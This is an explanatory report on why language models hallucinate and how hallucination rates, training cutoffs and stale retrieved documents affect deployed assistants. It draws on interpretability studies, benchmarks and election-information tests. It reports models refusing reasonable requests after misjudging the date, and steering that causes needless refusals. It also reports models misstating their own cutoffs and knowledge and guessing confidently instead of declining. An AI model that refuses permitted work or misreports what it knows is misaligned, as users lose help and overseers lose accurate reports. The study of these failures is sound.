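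A model doesn't have to be large to avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in that language. This is harder for a model that has learned some Māori, because it has to separate the questions it can answer from those it can't.

The database example proves that an error-free system can exist, but such a system may not be useful. Declining is also hard to get right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and still got 26% wrong. Kalai and colleagues partly blame standard model tests, which reward lucky guesses and give no credit for "I don't know".

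A separate branch of theory studies what any algorithm could achieve, whether or not it is calibrated. Here, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, which could stand for all true statements. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must output a string that the opponent has not yet revealed. It succeeds if, from some point on, it outputs only valid strings.

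Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors for every countable collection of languages, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Nobody knows in advance when the last error will come. Such an algorithm might produce only a tiny part of the language, but Kleinberg and Wei later found one that covers at least half of it, the best possible guarantee.

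Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the errors go on forever and study their rate. If $W_t$ is the set of steps up to time $t$ at which the algorithm's output is wrong, the rate is at most $\beta$ when:

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \frac{|W_t|}{t} \leq \beta$$

The paper proves that for every $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection of languages for which some algorithm achieves an error rate of $\beta$ but none can guarantee a lower one. For one such collection, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 10%, and for another, the opponent can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. The paper also shows that accepting more errors does not always let an algorithm cover more of the language.

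These results do not prove that hallucination is inevitable, because they require uncountable collections of languages. There are only countably many computer programs, so an uncountable collection must include languages whose strings no program can list. Nothing suggests that this is true of facts about birthdays or refunds. The algorithm also has to output a string at every step, so it does not have the option to decline, which Kalai and colleagues rely on.

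Allowing errors can also help an algorithm cover more of the language in this setting. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) considers an opponent who never reveals some of the valid strings, much as training text leaves out many true statements. If the opponent reveals almost nothing, the best known guarantee of coverage for an algorithm that eventually stops making errors is close to zero. The paper's algorithm covers nearly the whole language by continuing to make errors at a rate that shrinks towards zero.

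An algorithm that is wrong only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on has such a rate. It makes infinitely many errors, but only 19 in the first million steps. The theorem concerns only the long run, so it gives no error count for any particular stretch of output. It shows that an algorithm trained on a small part of the truth may have to choose between saying little and sometimes being wrong.

### Features for known and unknown names

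This theory does not explain what happens inside a trained model when it guesses. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this using sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can then strengthen or remove a feature and see how the reply changes.

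Ferrando and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. Some features, mostly in the middle layers, were active almost exclusively on known names, and others on unknown ones. A known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan", and an unknown-name feature to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same features responded this way across all four subjects.

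The features also affected the model's replies. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the smallest model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature from the weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

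Attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, are part of the mechanism. Some of these heads retrieve facts associated with a name. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made them draw less information from the name, even when the name was famous.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in a model that had only been pretrained, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have linked an existing familiarity signal to refusal. But a model can recognize a name without knowing the answer to a particular question about it. The researchers also looked for signs of uncertainty in questions that a chat model did answer, and found a feature that partly separated correct answers from errors before the model wrote anything. It scored 73 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, so it would miss many errors. Changing the familiarity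 features also had weaker effects in the larger models they tested.

### A default of declining

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used a more readable approximation of the model to trace how its features influence one another, then tested their conclusions by changing features in the original model.

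Researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognise the name. When it continued text outside a conversation format, it supplied "Pickleball". This is a reasonable prediction, since a sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" usually ends with a sport. When a user asked the assistant the same question, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him.

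The assistant's apology came from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default when a user asks something. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Michael Jordan's name had this effect, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they weakened these features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

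The mechanism can fail even when nobody interferes with it. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active and suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features enough, the model declined to answer. It apparently recognised Karpathy's name but could not recall a paper by him, and recognising the name was enough to make it guess instead of declining. A famous airline's name could similarly lead a model to guess at an obscure fare rule, although these experiments did not test that.

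This account is incomplete. Strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the changes that worked had to be far larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes.

### Committing too early

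In a larger study, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten openly available chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights on three sets of questions. Some questions were unanswerable, either because the supplied text lacked the necessary information or because no definite answer existed.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate what they call the margin just before a model begins its reply. They take the highest raw score of any token that would start an answer and subtract the highest score of any token that would start an admission of ignorance. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did carry some information about which questions they could not answer. But it was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions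 on average, and for 41% in the worst model.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feedforward layer. They set the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them all. Most gates gave way, but those on a median of 5.2% of each model's components resisted. The researchers call these components the commit-abstain circuit. Components that promote answering tend to come in earlier layers than those that promote abstention, which often act after about 80% of the layers and are frequently too weak to reverse the earlier push toward answering.

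Removing the abstention components switched 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. Surprisingly, removing the answering components also made the models answer more, switching 31.7% of decisions to answering and 3.4% to abstaining. These components seem both to push towards an answer and to help separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Without them, the margin became a much poorer guide to whether a question was answerable.

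Moderately amplifying the abstention components cut the rate of answering unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of declining answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effect. At ten times normal strength, the answering components almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but the abstention components did not eliminate unsupported answers even at a thousand times.

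The circuit contains more information than the models use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide from the circuit's activity whether to answer, and it was right 81.4% of the time, against about 69% for the models' own margins. A classifier trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit did barely better than the margins, so the useful signal seems to be concentrated in the circuit. Unnecessary refusals also dropped from 32.0% to 12.7%, so the better decisions did not come from extra caution.

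Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline to answer by default, but a familiar name can switch that default off. In the ten models Nguyen and colleagues studied, the push towards answering builds up first and the correction comes late. The two accounts may describe different cases, since Lindsey and colleagues studied a few questions about people and Nguyen and colleagues studied questions with no available answer. The second study therefore does not cover confident errors on questions that do have an answer, such as giving the wrong title for one of Karpathy's papers.

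## What a hallucination rate measures

Published hallucination rates for language models run from about 1% to over 80%. Part of the spread comes from the tasks, since recalling an obscure fact from memory is much harder than summarising a page in the context. The rest comes from researchers dividing the number of hallucinations by different totals, so the same set of answers can produce a rate of 37% or 86%.

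### One set of answers, several rates

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It gets 57 right and 37 wrong, and declines the other 6.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57 of 100 questions | 57% |
| Errors among all questions | 37 of 100 | 37% |
| Errors among answers given | 37 of 94 | 39% |
| Errors among questions not answered correctly | 37 of 43 | 86% |
| Net score | 57 minus 37 | +20 |

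These numbers are close to a real case. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model from spring 2026, had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 at its highest reasoning setting, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At the next setting down, it gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

A customer who is about to ask a question has a 37% chance of getting a wrong answer. If the model answers rather than declines, the chance that its answer is wrong is 39%. The 86% figure measures the model's caution, since it is how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it could not produce the right one.

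That last rate can mislead anyone who reads it as a share of all replies. A model that gets 95 questions right and 5 wrong, and never declines, scores 100%, although only 5% of its replies are false. Another model that gets 10 right and 18 wrong, and declines 72, scores only 20%, but 64% of the answers it gives are wrong.

### How AA-Omniscience works

GPT-5.5's figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark whose hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* for Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

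A software agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and revises or removes the ambiguous ones. One question is which type of error JavaScript raises when a program applies the delete operator to "super.prop". The developers try each question on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set is hard. The model under test gets no documents or tools and is instructed to answer only if it is confident.

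A second model then sorts each reply into one of four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, a reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies in these groups, in that order, then:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

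$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The questions were very hard for the models of November 2025. Only three of 36 had a net score above zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, because it was only slightly less accurate and guessed less often.

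In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced this version with v1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to the firm's methods description, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm dropped questions that had become too easy or that it had already made public, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or wrong.

### Results for current models

The table gives v1.1 results from autumn 2026, reported by Artificial Analysis (2026) and in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones using the formulas above.

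| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 70% | 46 | about 22 |

OpenAI's newer models guess as readily as Anthropic's. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest. The most accurate models therefore do not have the lowest hallucination rates on this measure.

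Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score but would behave very differently in a service. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 20 more correct answers than Argon and about 20 more wrong ones. These cancel out in the net score because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds. A model therefore raises its expected score by guessing whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

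An airline that has to honour a wrong refund promise might prefer a heavier penalty for wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost three points, Argon would score about 42 and Fable 5.1 about 2, and guessing would raise a model's expected score only when its chance of being right was above 75%. Researchers can also tell the model the penalty in advance, as some have done with SimpleQA.

A model's hallucination rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a rate of 15% on the original version of the benchmark in September, but a month later its rate on v1.1 was 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis describes scores on the two versions as mostly aligned and does not explain Argon's drop. Argon may respond more cautiously to the new questions, or Google may have changed the model, which was available only to selected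 users. In either case, a rate from one version is a poor baseline for a rate from the other.

### The 4.2% attributed to Gemini 4 Carbon

In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reports that Carbon hallucinated on 4.2% of the benchmark's factual questions. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 11% and Argon at 4%, so Voss probably attributed Argon's rate to Carbon.

The denominator is wrong as well. The benchmark defines Carbon's 11% as a share of the 42% of questions that it failed to answer correctly. That is about 4.6% of all questions, or about 7% of Carbon's answers if none of them were partially correct. Voss's sentence is therefore nearly true of Carbon, apparently by coincidence, but 4.2% is not Carbon's hallucination rate.

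The article misreads another model's rate in the same way. Voss writes, citing Stanford's AI Index, that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions. Artificial Analysis did list a version of that model at 22%, but as a share of the questions it did not get right. This mistake overstates a cautious model's errors by only a few points, but it would raise Fable 5.1's count from 22 wrong answers per 100 questions to 70.

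### When the source is supplied

When a model summarizes a document, everything it needs is in the context. It can still misread the source or add to it, but it doesn't have to guess at missing facts. Hallucination rates are much lower for this task.

Vectara, a retrieval software company, runs a public leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarise documents. A separate detection model checks each summary for content that the document does not support. Voss gives rates from the July 2026 update of 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for an unspecified Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, so a newer and larger model is not necessarily more faithful to its source. These rates are the percentage of summaries that contain unsupported content, and they do not measure how often the same models would invent an answer from memory.

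The hallucination rate in medical notes depends heavily on the unit counted. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check notes that language models had written from transcripts of consultations. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination.

That sounds negligible, but doctors use whole notes. If hallucinations fell on sentences independently, about 36% of notes with 30 sentences would contain at least one:

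$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30} \approx 0.36$$

In practice errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower the share of affected notes. The share would still be far above 1.47%.

The clinicians also looked for omissions, counting sentences in the transcripts instead of the notes. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, the notes left out 1,712 (3.45%) that they should have covered. Because the two rates have different denominators, adding or subtracting them makes no sense, and the counts are more useful. The clinicians rated 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning that they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. But omissions were so much more common that 286 of them were major, compared with 84 hallucinations.

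A hallucination rate alone would have missed most of the serious errors in these notes. A model could even score better by leaving things out, since a shorter note has fewer sentences that can be wrong. The study predates today's models, so its exact rates are out of date, but the trade-off between omissions and hallucinations applies to any service that summarises.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

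Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that overall scores barely changed, so they normally run it once. But individual answers can change from run to run even when the average is stable, which matters when thousands of customers ask the same question.

Google DeepMind released a test of this kind of consistency in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts that most people can answer easily, grouped into families of four closely related prompts. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

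The exam compares two ways of scoring repeated attempts. Under pass@4, a model succeeds if at least one of four attempts is right. Under pass^4, all four have to be. For a model with a probability $q$ of answering correctly each time, independently of its other attempts:

$$\text{pass@4} = 1-(1-q)^4 \qquad \text{pass}^4 = q^4$$

When $q$ is 97%, the first measure is above 99.99% and the second is about 89%. The exam extends both measures to whole families, so a model must also handle small changes to the question.

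The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They all reached 100% on the lenient family measure but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The weaker models could evidently do many of these tasks, but not every time.

Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%, and concludes that the best model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. But the one in thirteen is a share of families of questions, and a single wrong answer fails the whole family, so the share of individual questions the model gets wrong is smaller.

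The exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they favoured prompts on which a failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. An airline whose assistant handles only typed questions would avoid most of these failures, but it would still need to ask each test question more than once.

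### From a benchmark to an operator's own traffic

An operator can use AA-Omniscience to compare how readily models guess. Argon had the lowest hallucination rate among leading models on both versions of the benchmark, but its rate fell by almost three quarters between them. Large differences between models are therefore probably more stable across sets of questions than the exact percentages. The ranking may also depend on the subject, since models from three different laboratories led the six domains in the original results.

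The operator cannot read its own error rate from the leaderboard. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{errors among all questions} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{hallucination rate}$$

A benchmark measures how often a model fails to answer correctly and what share of those failures are wrong answers rather than refusals, but only for its own questions, which its developers chose to be difficult. If an airline's assistant fails on 5% of customers' questions and half of those failures are wrong answers, then 2.5% of all questions get a wrong answer. If it fails on 40% and the share is still half, 20% do. The airline can learn which figure is closer only from its own customers' questions.

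The tendency to guess may change too. AA-Omniscience instructs models to answer only when they are confident, while an airline's system prompt might tell its assistant to always be helpful. To measure the effect, the operator could run the benchmark's public questions with its own system prompt. Artificial Analysis put together the public set to give scores similar to those on the private questions, and the two agreed closely across 86 models. However, the questions are isolated and come without documents. HalluHard tests conversations of several turns, so it is closer to a support chat in that respect.

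No public benchmark includes this airline's refund rule, so the operator also has to grade a random sample of its own conversations. If it records how many replies were correct, partially correct, wrong or declined, it can calculate every rate in this section. The sample has to be fairly large. With four wrong answers among 200 replies, the measured error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. Even 300 replies with no errors would show only that the true rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

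The graders also need a current answer key, or they will mark expired rules as correct.

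## Outdated knowledge and the training cutoff

With a current answer key, the airline's graders will mark "90 days" as wrong in June, but they can't tell from the key where the old rule came from. Four dates matter. The stated cutoff is when the developer says the training data ends. The effective cutoff is the date that the model's knowledge of a given subject reflects, which can be years earlier. The third is the date the model treats as today's, which may be wrong. The fourth is the date of each document the service retrieves.

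The airline changed its rule in March. A model with a stated cutoff in May could still answer "90 days" because most of its training text about the airline is older than the change.

### Estimating an effective cutoff

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) introduced the effective cutoff with the example of someone who asks a model for tax advice. The developer advertises a cutoff of 2023, but the tax code the model learned dates from 2022.

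To estimate effective cutoffs, they took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and collected one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well a model predicted the opening of each version, using a quantity called perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

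Perplexity is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next. For each month, the researchers discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the perplexity values and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The method works without the training data but needs the model's token probabilities, so it suits open models better than proprietary ones.

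For some models, the result matched the official date. Several early open models were trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from that month. RedPajama, a later open model, was trained on a March 2023 copy, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama came from versions older than 2023, mostly through Common Crawl. A crawl from 2023 contains many old versions of articles, some from as far back as 2016. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses many. In one dataset, two copies of the same text survived because their spacing differed. The makers of another dataset excluded Wikipedia's own website, but copies on other sites still got in.

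Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile's makers deliberately included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A model trained on a deduplicated Pile had an earlier effective cutoff because older copies from the web made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text.

Something similar could easily happen to a refund rule. The airline has one page with the new rule, while travel blogs and forums may keep repeating the old one for years.

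The mismatch is larger in some newer models. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) repeated the Wikipedia test in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, using models whose training data ended in December 2023. Llama 3.1 8B best fitted Wikipedia versions from May 2019, and OLMo 2 7B best fitted those from September 2018.

They treat these gaps as errors in estimating when the training data ended, and propose a more accurate test based on verb tense. The model continues a phrase such as "In 2022 there", and they compare the probabilities of past forms like "was" with those of present and future forms like "is" and "will". The first year for which the past forms are less likely is the model's implied current year. Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, this estimate was off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia test.

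The verb test is better for finding out when a developer stopped collecting text. The Wikipedia test shows which version of a changing document the model fits best, which is closer to what the airline needs to know. But a model that fits the wording of an old page will not necessarily repeat the page's outdated facts when someone asks a question.

### Stated and measured cutoffs in newer models

Question-based tests also work on proprietary models. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about financial facts that became public that month. The models answered without documents, and guessing would get 25% right. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy that starts flat at a high level, falls in a straight line and ends flat at a low level.

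| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Accuracy reaches its low level | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |

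The last column gives the middle 90% of estimates when the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled questions.

All four models' accuracy reached its low level in or after the month of the stated cutoff. Because this date marks the end of the decline, a model can be less reliable even before its stated cutoff. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy, for example, began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff. The date when accuracy reached its low level also varied by subject, from March 2026 for questions about market-wide price movements to August 2026 for questions about economic policy.

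Anthropic states that the older Claude Haiku 4.5 has reliable general knowledge up to February 2025 and training data up to July 2025. Li and colleagues estimate that its accuracy fell from 37% to its low level of 27% in February. The estimate is uncertain by several months, but it suggests that the last months of training data added little to the model's financial knowledge.

A model can also contain information about events after its stated cutoff, as GPT-5.6 Sol apparently does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that stated cutoffs don't rule this out and recommends treating the release date as the latest possible limit of a model's knowledge. This matters to researchers who test whether models can predict events, but for an airline, the greater problem is a model whose knowledge ends before its stated cutoff.

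*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find dates when the average score changed abruptly. The average score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff that the paper lists for it. The model declined only 32% of the questions about events after the drop, so it often answered without good information.

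Claude Sonnet 4's score fell in February 2023 and again, almost to zero, in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop reflects a stage of training, with only partial updates after that date. But models from Moonshot, Mistral and Google had their first drop within a week of Claude's, so the questions may have become harder at that point. Claude also declined more questions after February 2023, and a refusal lowers the score even if the model has learned the fact.

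Tests of a single model can give very different cutoff dates. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, and its knowledge of news events seems to end in October 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), Qian, Wang and colleagues tested it on monthly economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and its accuracy fell to chance on data from after mid-2021. A small airline's refund rule probably gets less coverage than any of these subjects, so the model's effective cutoff for that rule could be even earlier.

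Models' own reports of their cutoffs are unreliable. Grok 4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year earlier than both the stated date and the measured one, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. Qian and colleagues also asked models whether they knew individual facts. GPT-5 reported knowing 38% of the facts but answered 76% of the questions correctly, including 61% of those about facts it had reported not knowing. Llama 3.3 overstated its knowledge. It continued to report knowing about events up to early 2023, although its accuracy had fallen to chance for events well over a year earlier.

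### Why an expired fact looks current

Nothing in the weights marks a fact as outdated. Pretraining adjusts the weights to predict old and new pages in the same way. If the training text mentions the airline's old 90-day rule 190 times and the new 30-day rule 10 times, a calibrated model with no other clue would answer "90 days" about 95% of the time. A page might give its date, but the model has only 10 mentions from which to learn that the later rule replaces the earlier one.

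Training data usually contains less text about recent events, because people go on writing about an event for years. If a model's training data ends in May, it includes only two months of text about a change in March. This may be why accuracy tends to decline gradually before a cutoff, although Li and colleagues did not test the cause. The decline can be steep for details. When they asked GPT-5.6 Sol for companies' quarterly earnings per share, 87% of its answers were close enough for results published before its accuracy began to decline, but only 31% were for results published after the decline ended.

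The mechanisms that make a model decline to answer probably offer little protection against outdated answers. In experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, a familiar name suppressed the features that lead to a refusal. A well-known airline's expired rule is also familiar to the model, and gives it a specific answer. The experiments did not cover expired facts, but nothing about the mechanism suggests that it would distinguish an old rule from a current one.

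Many questions also give no hint that the answer may have changed. Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed medical attention. The model relied on older and less protective US limits. It did not mention that the level matched a limit the EU had set in February 2024, or that its information might be out of date. The example is not purely about outdated knowledge, since a US standard does not lapse when the EU adopts its own. But the question sounded medical, with no request for the latest rules.

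A model that isn't told the date also has to assume one. van Adrichem and colleagues asked versions of OLMo 2 for the current year in ten different ways. Before post-training, the answers varied widely. After the first stage of post-training, every answer was 2023, the most common year in the examples used for that stage. When the researchers added 200 to all the years in those examples, the model gave the year as 2223.

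A model can apply the right rule and still give a wrong answer if it has the wrong date. Suppose a customer bought a ticket on May 20 and asks on June 10 whether a refund is still possible. The model needs today's date to count the days since the purchase. The same paper cites cases from 2025 in which models refused reasonable requests because they misjudged the date.

### When the search returns an old page

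A service can search for current documents instead of relying on the model's weights, but old documents stay online and in company files. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm these old documents do. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, wrote questions about those facts, and built a search engine that held both the old and new versions of each article.

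The top five results of an ordinary keyword search included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%.

The next test measured how models use the passages. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones in the context, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly, and expressed uncertainty on the rest. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, correct answers fell to 81% and wrong ones rose to 14%. The correct answer was in the context both times. The prompt also gave the current date, the date of each document, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

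Outdated passages were most harmful when the search found nothing current. The models then often gave confident wrong answers, but they tended to admit uncertainty when the search returned neither a current nor an outdated passage. An airline whose search returns only last year's policy page may therefore be worse off than one whose search returns nothing.

Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models which passages were current. When Llama 3.1 70B classified both the current and the outdated passage correctly, 4% of its answers were wrong, compared with 73% when it misclassified both. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The test also used nearly identical old and new versions of the same article, while the old pages that a real search returns vary much more.

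### Election rules before the 2026 midterms

Voting rules are a good test of current services because they change often and official sources publish them. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots in June 2026. All six could search the web. They asked 15 practical questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and analysts compared the replies with answers compiled from official sources.

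In English, 71% of the replies were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate in other ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated replies most often, at 20% in English. In 36 replies across both languages, it gave 2025 as the current election cycle.

Only 55% of the Spanish replies were accurate and complete, a lower share than in English. The drop was smallest for GPT-5.5, at 7 percentage points, and exceeded 20 points for Meta's Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini. Incomplete or unclear replies accounted for about 64% of the overall decline, even though the Spanish replies were about as long as the English ones or longer. The share of outdated or inaccurate replies also rose, from 12% to 18%, but this combined figure does not show how much of the increase was due to outdated information.

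Many outdated replies repeated rules that had once been correct. A court ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania officials cannot reject a mail-in ballot only because the voter left the date off the envelope or got it wrong. All six chatbots gave the opposite answer in at least one language. In Arizona, voters whose signatures do not match have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Every chatbot except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline of five business days.

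In Arizona, the models had similar scores, and the best reached only 70% accuracy. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that up-to-date information was hard to find, whichever model was searching. In other cases, the service apparently did not search. Only a third of the replies without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were.

The researchers chose states with recent changes and disputes, so these rates are probably higher than the national average. They asked each question once and used developer interfaces for five of the six models, which may lack the election safeguards of the public apps.

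Results are better for some questions. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, both tools' error rates fell to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 89% of the time. The rules in the other study had often changed recently or had many exceptions, which probably explains much of the difference.

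A service can also take current information from designated sources instead of relying on web search results. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would display voting information from Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press. Each organisation is then responsible for keeping its information current. An airline can similarly make one department responsible for its refund page.

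### Supplying the current date

The easiest remedy is to put today's date in the system prompt. This creates a conflict between the context and the weights, and van Adrichem and colleagues measured which one determines the output. They told models that the current year was some year between 1900 and 2250, then asked for the year directly and ran the verb test.

A small OLMo 2 model trained on such prompts gave the right year 95% of the time when asked directly, but its choice of verbs matched that year less than 2% of the time. Among larger models, Qwen3.5 27B gave the right year every time and passed the verb test for 53% of the years. Gemma 3 27B gave the right year for only 30% of the years. A model can therefore give the right year when asked and still write about recent years as if they were in the future.

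The remedy probably works better in practice than it did in these tests, because a deployed model is usually only a year or two past its training cutoff. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the small model's verb tenses matched that year exactly.

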